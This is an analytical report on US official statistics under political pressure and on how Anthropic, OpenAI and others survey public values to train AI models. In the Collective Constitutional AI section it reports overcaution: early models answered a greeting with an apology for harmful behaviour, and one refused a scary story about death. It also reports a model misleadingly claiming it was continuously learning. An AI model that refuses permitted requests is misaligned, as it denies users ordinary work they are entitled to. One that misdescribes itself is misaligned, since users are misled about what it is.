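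The monthly change in employment is a small difference between two large totals, so a slight correction to either total can alter it substantially. Suppose the first estimates of employment are 159.40 million in one month and 159.55 million in the next, a gain of 150,000. If late replies lower the second total by less than a tenth of 1%, to 159.41 million, the gain shrinks to 10,000. The 258,000 jobs removed from the estimates in August 2025 were about 0.16% of total employment.

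President Trump ordered the dismissal of the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", according to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025), and complained that mistakes were "always to the negative". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also accused her of helping his opponent, Kamala Harris, before the 2024 election.

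The only evidence offered for the accusation was the revisions themselves, and they were weak support for it. The first estimates for May and June had been too high, so for weeks the public had thought hiring was stronger than it was. Someone trying to embarrass the president would be unlikely to start by overstating job growth. McEntarfer also had little opportunity to manipulate the estimates. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) explains that the commissioner has no role in producing the job estimates and does not see them until shortly before publication.

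A better argument was that the first estimates had become unreliable. Stephen Miran, then the top White House economist, told Axios that the bureau needed "fresh eyes" to deal with the huge revisions. NewsBusters, a conservative site, made the same case in *BLS Employment Report Errors Have Been Four Times Larger than Usual* (2025). The complaint has some basis. That September the preliminary annual correction lowered employment in March 2025 by 911,000, so the monthly figures had been overstating job growth since well before the election. But this is error, in the terms used earlier, and it has known causes, such as the difficulty of estimating jobs at firms that have just opened or closed. A new commissioner could ask for more money or better methods, but dismissing the old one would not fix late replies from employers, which also cause revisions.

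Even so, the dismissal could affect later figures, because whoever runs the bureau now knows that a bad jobs report can end their career. In the small model of bias, the dismissal raised the gain from shading a figure. The career staff who make the estimates may feel that pressure less directly, as long as they keep their job protection.

### A new commissioner and a smaller bureau

Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the BLS, as its commissioner, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran the bureau in the meantime. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Matsumoto had joined the BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House when Trump picked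 him, which might worry people who want the bureau kept separate from the White House. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, was reassured that he came from inside the bureau and had no record of political writing.

Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the BLS would announce changes in advance with the supporting research. The Senate confirmed him hours after the BLS published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

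He took over a weakened organisation. More than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026, according to Mutikani, and most of its advertised jobs were entry-level. In 2025 the BLS had reduced the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes for lack of resources. The agency had been underfunded for years under both parties, and the layoffs and resignations of 2025 weakened it further. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, July 2026) includes the BLS and the Census Bureau among the agencies harmed by the federal staffing cuts. In August the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott pressed for a hearing on how the losses affected key data (Heckman, 2026, *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny*).

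Smaller agencies lost more of their staff. The National Center for Education Statistics went from about 100 employees to 12, according to The Week's *White House depletes education statistics agency amid a schooling crisis*. The center is one of the 16 recognised agencies, so its department must let it allocate its own staff, but with 12 employees it has few to allocate.

The main change at the Department of Homeland Security, whose statistics office is not on the list of 16, was in how much it published. Marc Rosenblum, who ran the office until July 2026, told Malleck in the interview *The Statistician in Charge of Immigration Data Under Trump Quit This Summer* that the department had greatly reduced public reporting while he continued to prepare internal reports for its leaders and the White House. He had published figures throughout the first Trump administration. Rosenblum isn't a neutral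 witness, since he says he left partly because he disagreed with the administration's agenda, but he describes something close to the Rayner doctrine, in which statistics serve the government first.

### The president posts jobs data early

American officials still get the kind of early access to statistics that the ONS ended in 2017. White House economists receive the jobs report on Thursday afternoon, promise in writing to keep it confidential and write a summary for the president, according to the Associated Press article *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures* (2026). The public gets the report at 8.30 on Friday morning.

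On the evening of Thursday 8 January 2026, about 12 hours early, Trump posted a chart from the summary showing that private employers had added 654,000 jobs since January 2025. The public figures up to November showed a gain of 687,000, according to Insider.gr's *Ο Τραμπ δημοσίευσε στα social media στοιχεία για τις θέσεις εργασίας*, which cites Bloomberg. A trader who compared the two totals would have found a fall of 33,000 and could have guessed that Friday's news would be weak. The fall combined a gain of 37,000 in December with downward revisions of 70,000, according to Saphir's *Some U.S. jobs data was posted early on Truth Social*, but the trader could not have known this breakdown.

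Markets hardly moved after the early disclosure. CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday* reported that the White House called the disclosure inadvertent and said it was reviewing its procedures. Trump told reporters, "When people give me things, I post them." Groshen told the Associated Press that early disclosure can in principle lead to fines or jail, but that past offenders had usually faced only minor consequences.

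OMB's rule also bars executive branch employees from discussing the figures for a period after release, which is an hour according to Saphir and 30 minutes according to Insider.gr. In June 2018, Trump hinted at a strong report about an hour before it came out. No one at OMB can discipline a president, so his compliance with the embargo is voluntary.

Leaks can also happen without a motive. In 2024, under President Biden, the BLS released inflation and employment data at the wrong times. The Labor Department's inspector general concluded that the agency still needed better safeguards, according to *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026).

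### Changes to the rules in 2026

Bloomberg Law's *Stuart Levenbach, Trump's CFPB Choice, Is Now Chief Statistician* (2026) reported that Levenbach, an OMB official, became Chief Statistician in January 2026. Trump had already nominated him to lead the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so the person responsible for the independence of 16 agencies was also the president's choice for a policy job.

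In June the administration banned differential privacy, a family of techniques that add small random amounts to published numbers so that nobody can identify a person from them. A neighbourhood with three disabled veterans might appear in a table with two or five. Scientists disagree about the technique because the added noise makes figures for small places less accurate. But Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* traces the ban to unfounded claims that the technique gave Democratic states extra population in the census. The Census Bureau added no noise to the 2020 state totals, which determine seats in Congress, so the technique could not have had that effect.

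Statisticians now have to merge small groups into larger ones or leave them out, so rural areas and minorities may lose much of their data. The 2025 results of the American Community Survey, which replaced the long form of the American census, came out at the end of October 2026, six weeks late, and the next set had no release date. The survey's head, Donna Daily, left on 13 November. Some anonymous sources told Talking Points Memo that she had clashed with political appointees over the ban, while others described a more general conflict. The Trust Regulation requires a parent department to let its statistical agency determine its own methods, and the ban seems incompatible with that.

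On 18 August the Census Bureau published an unsigned report on voting by non-citizens. It came from a team with ties to a think tank founded by former Trump officials. The next day the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). Under the old text, findings were not to be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". Robert Santos, a former Census Bureau director nominated by Biden, thought the department might have changed the policy to fit what it had just done.

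The Trust Regulation still forbids the Commerce Department to require clearance of content from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The economist Justin Wolfers therefore went too far, for these two agencies, when he argued in *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics* (2026) that the administration was now free to suppress a finished finding. Commerce's other scientific agencies, such as the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which provides weather data, don't have this second layer of protection. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that departments were supposed to be writing the regulation's safeguards into their own rules, and that Commerce had done the opposite.

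In September the administration proposed leaving some non-citizens out of the 2030 census count that allocates seats in Congress, although the Constitution requires counting the "whole number of persons in each state". It also wants to stop using the census to collect data on race and ethnicity. According to NPR's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Department to explain its policy change and say whether OMB had been involved. Like Canada's decision in 2010, the census proposals concern what to measure and whom to count. Full control over its methods would not necessarily protect a statistical agency from such decisions.

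### Which safeguards held

| Safeguard | What happened | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Career staff calculate the job estimates | No known interference | The president, by weakening staff job protection |
| The Senate confirms the commissioner | Opposition from senators of the president's party helped stop one nominee | Congress |
| The commissioner's four-year term | The president ended it in the second year | The president, at any time |
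| The embargo on jobs data | The president broke it without penalty | OMB, part of the White House |
| The agency's choice of methods | Overridden on privacy | OMB, by amending the regulation |
| Commerce's ban on interference | The department deleted it | The department |

The safeguards that held needed the cooperation of many people or the consent of another branch of government, while the others depended on the self-restraint of the officials they were meant to constrain. The safeguard in the first row may be less secure than it looks. The administration plans to reclassify about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy, which unions say would make them easier to dismiss. Groshen told Mutikani she feared the administration would reclassify statisticians, who do not make policy even though their numbers affect it.

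### Altered figures, lost trust and lost capacity

There is no evidence that anyone has altered the American job or inflation figures, and the BLS has continued to publish bad news. Employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*), when economists had expected a gain of about 86,000 (REBusinessOnline, *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*). The same BLS report cut the September and October estimates by a combined 78,000 jobs. The September estimate had earlier risen from 29,000 to 60,000 (IndustryWeek, *October Jobs Report*, 2026), and it now fell to 3,000. Late survey replies cause revisions like these, and anyone manipulating the figures to look better would be unlikely to raise an estimate and then cut it.

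A published job loss doesn't prove that the figures are genuine, since someone could have changed a loss of 40,000 jobs to one of 6,000. The better protection is comparison with unemployment insurance records, which employers file with 50 state governments run by both parties. A false employment series would eventually diverge from those records. Similar rival measurements revealed that Argentina's price index was false. But the comparison takes up to a year, covers employment and not prices, and depends on the BLS reporting any gap.

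The evidence of lost trust is weaker than headlines suggest. Most of it is warnings from economists, former officials and data users, who know the system well but also have a professional stake in it. Their worry matters because they would explain a suspicious figure to everyone else. But we can't tell from their warnings how many Americans now disbelieve the unemployment rate, or how many already did before August 2025.

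Lost capacity is much easier to document. A 43-day government shutdown stopped the household survey, so the United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap of its kind in the bureau's history. The monthly inflation rates for October and November are also missing. These gaps were a side effect of a budget dispute and did not require any intent to suppress data. The reduced price sample and the discontinued producer indexes will do longer-lasting damage, because they leave outsiders with less data to compare when checking whether a figure is honest.

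## How AI companies measure public values for training, 2023 to 2026

An American president can dismiss the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but career staff still calculate the job figures. An AI company that asks the public how its model should behave does not divide the work this way, because it commissions the survey, interprets the answers and trains the model on its conclusions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both tried to measure public values this way since 2023, with about a thousand people at a time.

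### From a survey answer to a trained model

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot should write speeches attacking politicians. It first decides whose opinion counts, and a survey firm recruits, say, a thousand adults in one country. The company then decides how to ask them. It can have them vote on a general rule, or show them several replies to the same request and ask which is best. The two methods may give different results, because someone who thinks an AI should stay neutral may still prefer the wittiest speech.

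Next, the company combines the answers. If 60% of people would allow the speeches and the rest object strongly, it has to decide whether 60% is enough. There is an international definition of the unemployment rate but no agreed definition of what the public wants.

The company then turns the result into training material, which can be a written rule or preference data (sets of replies ranked from better to worse). Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, uses a list of written principles called a constitution. A model writes two replies to a request, and a second model, the grader, picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices become preference data, and the company trains its chatbot to give the kind of reply the grader would pick. Finally, the company tests the chatbot and decides whether to release it.

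Members of the public supply the answers and sometimes propose questions. The company, or a partner it has chosen, decides the rest.

### Anthropic's public constitution, 2023

Anthropic's employees wrote the first constitution for Claude. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, trained an experimental model on principles from the public instead. CIP had set up "Alignment Assemblies" earlier that year to find out how collective input could shape AI.

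*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in the pilots, which lacked this requirement, had been confused and gone off topic. The researchers assumed the requirement would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having discussed generative AI in the past month. People familiar with AI may also hold different opinions about it. Anthropic (2026) found that Americans who used AI daily, both at work and at home, worried less than the general public about every harm on its list.

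Participants used Polis, an open-source website for large group discussions. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers had supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

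CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275. Many of those removed were presumably duplicates or nonsense, but some were real opinions. For example, the researchers excluded a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of reporting anything. That reason is weaker now that some AI systems can send email.

#### How votes became principles

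Polis's software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, with roughly two thirds in one and one third in the other. The researchers gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. If 86% of each group agreed, the statement scored 0.74 and passed. If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agreed, it scored 0.69 and failed, despite higher overall support of about 88%. Because the score was the product of the two shares, and neither can exceed 100%, a statement needed at least about 72.3% agreement in both groups. The smaller group could therefore block any statement it disliked.

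*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring was designed to avoid majority rule and did protect the smaller of the two groups, but it did not protect minorities that the software had not identified. Members of a small religion, for example, might be spread across both groups and outvoted in each.

The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If 90% of people in each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.81 and passes with two groups, but scores 0.66 and fails with four. Chance also affects the results, because each participant voted on only a small part of the list. Surviving statements received at most about 140 votes on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 voters, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance probably determined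 whether some statements near the cut-off passed.

#### What the researchers decided after the vote

Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, which preceded the paper, is unusually open about the judgement calls involved. The table lists the main ones made between the vote and the training, with alternatives that the researchers mention or that their own criticisms suggest.

| Choice | What the researchers did | Alternative |
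|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution | Use every statement and weight it by its support |
| Duplicates | Merged similar statements | Keep them, which might have reflected majority opinion better |
| Wording | Rewrote each statement as an instruction to choose one response over another | Insert the original words into a standard template |
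| Importance | Gave the principles equal weight | Ask people which principles mattered most |
| Training requests | Reused the requests written for Anthropic's constitution | Write requests that fit the new principles |

The cut-off favoured statements that hardly anyone would oppose. The final 75 principles include choosing the response that is "most acceptable" and the one with "the most good qualities". A statement putting the common good before individual rights and another putting individual liberty before collective welfare both failed for lack of consensus. The public therefore gave Anthropic the least guidance on questions that divide people, where the company's own values are likely to matter most.

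The researchers found that about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. Some of this agreement between the public and Anthropic was not independent, because it came from example statements that the researchers had supplied. One similarity that Anthropic highlights, a principle on "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", repeats almost word for word an example that the researchers had based on Anthropic's constitution. At least nine of the 21 examples reached the final list in some form. Huang and colleagues think the examples are unlikely to have made a material difference, because participants added so many other statements. The nine do reflect real preferences, because participants voted for them, but people may approve a well-drafted statement that they would never have proposed.

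#### What the trained model did

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. Early versions of both were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for harmful behaviour. Staff fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training, which no participant had voted on. Anthropic says the weighting mattered much more than it had expected.

The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. On harmlessness, Anthropic's post reports no significant difference, while the later paper reports a barely significant gap of 22 Elo points, apparently in favour of the company's own constitution. A gap of that size means that raters would prefer the higher-rated model in about 53% of comparisons, so the disagreement matters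 little in practice.

One test compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of real Americans. The model trained on public input resembled the public slightly less than the model trained without it, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think it declined more political questions because its constitution favoured impartiality. If so, the model resembled the public less because it followed the public's wish for impartiality, and comparing a model's opinions with the public's can't show whether developers have measured public values successfully.

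None of the tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. Some replies reflected particular principles, but not always in a way that voters are likely to have wanted. One principle favours the response that is "least scary", and the model refused to write a scary story about death, though people who don't want an AI to be scary may still want it to write ghost stories. Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes, and the model told a user that it was continuously learning and improving. That was misleading at best, and the constitution also contains several principles about truthfulness. The researchers had left the model to resolve such conflicts.

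*Collective Constitutional AI* shows that public input can change a model, but not that the model changed in the way the public asked. In *C3AI* (2025), other researchers noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

This research had little effect on Anthropic's products. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In 2026 it published a new constitution, which it treats as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. According to TechInformed, Claude uses this document to write training examples and rank possible replies. People outside the company can comment on the document, but Anthropic decides what it contains.

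### OpenAI's grants and its collective alignment study

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered outsiders ten grants of $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI said the experiments would not bind its decisions, at least at first. In January 2024 it announced an internal team to build on them.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI says it provides a shared internal framework for training, evaluation and governance. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), the company said it had run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and that the pilots informed some of its changes to the Spec.

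OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, a fuller study, followed in August 2025. It describes about 1,000 participants who could read English and lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI chose requests where the ideal reply was a matter of opinion and generated four possible replies to each. Participants ranked the replies to between 5 and 20 requests and explained their choices. This avoided one weakness of Anthropic's exercise, in which people approved general rules without seeing how a model would apply them. But because OpenAI chose every request and generated every reply, it had more control over what people could express a view on.

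To compare these rankings with its rules, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model read the Model Spec and rank the same replies. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI does not explain the calculation in its summary. If the figure is the share of reply pairs that the model and the participants ranked in the same order, random guessing would score 50%, so 80% would show less agreement than it seems to.

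OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec. The model might have agreed with people nearly as often without seeing the Model Spec. Running it both ways would have shown how much of the agreement was due to the Model Spec.

Disagreement was greatest over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of using this disagreement to amend the rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to those of participants. In the other, a researcher read people's rankings and explanations and proposed changes. The automated method missed the researcher's inference that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI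 wants to consult many more people, and one researcher can't read a million people's explanations.

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, considering the company's safety policy, product changes already under way and practical constraints. OpenAI says changes to more fundamental rules are less likely to succeed. It adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, OpenAI did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica.

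OpenAI has a reasonable argument for overriding participants in such cases. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and someone who likes a persuasive political message may not have thought about a campaign sending a million of them, each written for its recipient. They also did not have to weigh erotica against the safety of children. But these are limits of OpenAI's study design, and better questions could have raised both points. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company would have looked as hard for objections to findings it liked.

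OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. But it published the survey data, and it publishes dated versions of its rules, such as the *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025, so anyone can look for a survey finding in the rules. It is much harder to find out whether a new sentence in the rules has changed what ChatGPT does.

### Research on users and on the wider public

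Anthropic's largest exercises asked people what they wanted from AI in their lives, not how a model should answer a given request. The company built Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses Claude to interview people, and first tested it on 1,250 professionals. In one week in December 2025, Anthropic used it to interview 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries in 70 languages, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. One question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand.

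*What 81,000 people want from AI* reports what Anthropic says it believes is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted. Despite its size, the study is not representative, because every participant already used Claude. Claude also classified the answers, so it may have affected both what people were willing to say about AI and how their complaints were counted. Anthropic says its researchers help validate the findings and that it tells participants beforehand how it plans to use their answers. beSpacific lists the study's first author as Saffron Huang, who led the writing of the 2024 paper on the public constitution while at CIP. Anthropic and its former outside partner have therefore drawn on some of the same expertise.

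The Anthropic Public Record included people who don't use AI. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and Anthropic published the results in June 2026. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%. Anthropic published the low figure for AI companies, which is some evidence that a company can report unwelcome findings about itself.

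Anthropic still made choices that affected the headlines. It reported that 64% of Americans worried about losing jobs to AI, counting anyone who chose one of the top four points on a five-point scale, including people who were only somewhat worried. It also presented the results alongside its own policy proposals, so it both produced the survey and used it in public debate. Anthropic does not say that it trains models on the answers. They would be hard to use directly, since knowing that people fear unemployment doesn't establish how a chatbot should answer a question.

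In April 2026 Anthropic launched another survey, about how people think AI is changing their work. Anthropic (2026) reported initial findings in its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. It also let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analyse about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May. Each group chose its own research questions, which were about how people use Claude rather than what the public thinks Claude should do. By contract, Anthropic could review their work only to protect user privacy and confidential information, to remove details that might help people break its usage policies, and to check accuracy. Anthropic thus gave up a general right to edit, though it could still challenge an unwelcome conclusion by disputing its accuracy.

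Research on users can influence a model without becoming training data. An employee who reads that many people fear becoming dependent on AI might add a rule about encouraging users to think for themselves. Anthropic hopes for some influence, since one stated purpose of the interviews was to "center humans in the development of models". But this influence is much harder to trace than a published vote or an amended rule, because nobody outside the company knows which findings its staff had in mind.

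### Projects outside the companies

Some projects ask people about AI without an AI company in charge. Since 2024, CIP has run Global Dialogues, which in each round asks about a thousand people in dozens of countries for their views and publishes the answers. PRISM, a dataset that the Oxford researcher Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues released in 2024, contains about 8,000 conversations in which 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, rated replies from 21 language models. It links each rating to information about the person who gave it, so researchers can see whether, for example, older and younger people prefer different replies.

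PRISM is closer to training material than Global Dialogues because it already consists of ratings of replies. A developer would first have to turn most Global Dialogues answers into rules, making the same choices about cut-offs and wording that Anthropic and CIP faced in 2023.

Neither project is wholly separate from the AI industry. CIP worked with Anthropic on the public constitution, and PRISM's funding included a grant from Meta. Both projects publish their data, although PRISM's licence does not allow commercial use of the models' replies. A developer may have trained on parts of either dataset without announcing it. The organisers can publish results that AI companies dislike, but can't make any company act on them.

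The table shows who filled each role in the exercises that produced data. Outsiders may find mistakes where they can reanalyse published data, but nobody is required to look for them.

| Exercise | Producer | Checker | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and CIP | Peer reviewers of the paper, and anyone who reanalyses the votes | Anthropic, for an experimental model and later one principle |
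| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal reviewers, and anyone who reanalyses the data | OpenAI, for the Model Spec |
| Interviews with Claude users, 2025 | Anthropic, with Claude as interviewer | Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic, for research on users |
| Anthropic Public Record, 2025 | Anthropic and YouGov | No separate body named | Anthropic, for research and policy debate |
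| Studies of Claude conversations, 2026 | Stanford, Oxford and METR, with Anthropic's data and tool | Anthropic, on limited grounds | The research groups and Anthropic |
| Global Dialogues, from 2024 | CIP | Anyone who reanalyses the data | Any developer or researcher |
| PRISM, 2024 | Kirk and colleagues | Peer reviewers, and anyone who reanalyses the data | Any researcher, and developers within the licence |

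## Whether measuring public values should be separated from AI companies

Some writers on AI object to companies choosing the values their models follow. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM ratings, describes the companies' power to define truth and good behaviour for the whole world as "private, unaccountable sovereignty", and calls for regulation and public participation. But most such proposals deal more with who should decide how models behave than with who should measure what people want.

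### What others have proposed

Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) comes closest to proposing this separation. He would keep Anthropic's idea of training a model on a written constitution but have the public write it. For a system that a government uses, a legislature or agency would adopt the rules. For a company's model, they might come from an industry code that a regulator supervises, a municipal body or a professional order. A representative group of citizens would hear opposing briefings and deliberate. The institution adopting the rules would have to reply to the group's conclusions and either adopt them or justify departing from them. Abiri would require this only for systems that significantly affect speech, opportunities or legal decisions. He warns that without credible representation and a duty to reply, the public would see the process as ceremonial. His earlier *Public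 Constitutional AI* (2024) also proposes "AI courts", public bodies that would produce example cases for training.

This would take more from AI companies than statistical reforms took from ministers, who lost control of the unemployment figure but still decide what to do about unemployment. Abiri would also take away the companies' power to decide how to act on the measurements.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) ranks arrangements by how much power a company gives up. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 it consults the public, but chooses the question and interprets the answer. At level 2 the public process produces a usable rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria set in advance. At level 3 the result is binding, and at level 4 certain events, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically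 start a binding process. At level 5 the public system also decides when and how to hold such processes. Ovadya and colleagues note that specialist third parties often run the consultations, much as vendors supply election systems. At level 1 the company chooses the question even if an outside vendor runs the consultation.

They place Anthropic's public constitution of 2023 at about level 1. They argue it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would merge, rewrite, and accept or reject the public's statements. That would have taken few resources and no new institution.

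Other writers want citizens' assemblies. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a recommendation for a standing assembly in Britain. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that an assembly state the public's values and later review whether institutions followed them. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes that the public set the rules and own governing stakes in powerful AI companies.

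None of these authors calls for a body that only measures public values, with a second body to check its work. The case for that arrangement is an inference from official statistics, as are the arguments and designs below, except those attributed to a named author.

### What a company gains by measuring values itself

Suppose people want a chatbot to admit when it is unsure and to suggest a break after two hours of conversation. The first costs a company little, but the second reduces use of its product. A company that asks people only about uncertainty can truthfully report that the public got what it wanted.

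Choosing whom to survey also gives a company an opportunity to influence the results. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) points out that research on AI users leaves out non-users, who may have the most reason to object to AI. In the survey Anthropic published in June 2026, 70% of Americans who didn't use AI worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. A company that surveyed only its customers would therefore underestimate how much the public worries about job losses.

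The producer also decides how to count responses. Anthropic asked people to pick their top three hopes from a list of 17, but let them flag as many of 20 possible harms as they liked and rate each one. The leading hope, curing diseases, scored 48%, and the leading fear, job losses, scored 64%. Anthropic warns readers that the two numbers aren't comparable, but a headline writer could easily put them side by side. The method made fear look more widespread than hope, which an AI company is unlikely to want, so a producer's choices don't always serve its interests.

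Finally, the producer decides what to publish. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, illustrate selective reporting with an ONS survey of British adults, in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits and 14% thought the opposite. Someone who saw only these two figures would conclude that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, and would miss that the largest group, 43%, thought the risks and benefits were equal. Dreksler and colleagues add that some companies and political pollsters generally keep their findings private.

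Some evidence suggests that training data already lean towards what AI companies sell. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) cites a study of the human-feedback datasets used to train models, which found that the datasets mostly reflected the value of acquiring information and knowledge, and gave less weight to well-being and civic values. A commercial motive could explain this, but so could the fact that people go to chatbots for information.

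A company has a reason to measure public values accurately, because a chatbot that annoys people loses customers. But it has less commercial reason to consider people who are affected without being customers, such as a teacher whose pupils use the chatbot for homework. It can also keep an accurate finding for its own engineers and publish a more flattering one. Separation therefore matters most when a company tells the public or a legislature that its model reflects what people want, and is unnecessary for product research such as finding out which voice customers prefer.

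### One question asked in two ways

Small changes in wording can affect the data used in training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026; RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) reports a small survey in which 15 people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were, from 1 to 100. The survey included two pairs of requests, each with the same meaning but different wording. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between versions, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Only about two of the 15 people changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift. The result justifies little more than running a proper study.

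*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a more deliberate test. People comparing two examples of a machine's behaviour may judge them by the total reward each one earned or by how far each fell short of the best available choices. The researchers wrote a version of the question to encourage each way of judging, and a neutral version. Models trained on answers to the steered questions behaved near-optimally more often than those trained on answers to the neutral one. The researchers wanted to make training more accurate, but a company could use the same technique to get an answer it preferred.

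The figures in this example are hypothetical because neither study asked the public about a rule a company might adopt. A polling firm randomly splits 1,000 adults into two halves and asks each half one of these questions.

| Wording (hypothetical results) | Yes | No | Share in favour of giving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should an AI company forbid its model to give medical advice? | 44% | 56% | 56% |
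| Should an AI company allow its model to give medical advice? | 39% | 61% | 39% |

If the company follows the majority, its model gives medical advice when people are asked whether to forbid it, but refuses when they are asked whether to allow it. Logically, the two questions should produce the same policy, since anyone who wouldn't forbid the advice should allow it. A company planning to sell a health chatbot would prefer to ask about forbidding, and could defend that as a normal question.

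An independent producer would also have to choose its wording and might have its own preferences, but it would have less to lose by asking both versions of the question and publishing both results. With 500 people answering each version, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 17 would show that many people had no settled view. That finding would be useful, though inconvenient for a company that has to write a rule.

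Established pollsters run into the same problem. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a post on the research blog secondraven, compares two 2025 polls. Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks and found Americans about evenly split, while Pew found far more of them concerned than excited. The blog's researchers repeated one of the polls with 500 adults, interviewed them about their answers, and concluded that people had different things in mind when they heard "AI".

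### What a checker could test

A serious objection to creating a regulator for values measurement is that there is no independent record of what the public wants to check surveys against. Economists exposed Argentina's false inflation rate by collecting prices themselves, but nobody can look up whether the public wants a chatbot to give medical advice.

The objection limits what a regulator could do, but a regulator could still be useful. It could audit the claim that "44% of adults answered yes to this question," though no one can audit the claim that "the public wants this rule." It could check whether the company fixed its wording and its cut-off before seeing the answers, how the company chose the sample, and whether it dropped any questions from the published results. The regulator could then pay another team to ask new people the same questions.

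A failed replication of a public values survey would be harder to interpret than a false price index. If a second survey disagrees with the first, the cause may be a bad sample, a real change of mind or indecision. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study that asked the same people, in ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should receive a kidney, changing only the order of the questions. The paper warns that unstable answers could leave an AI tool misaligned with the people whose judgments trained it.

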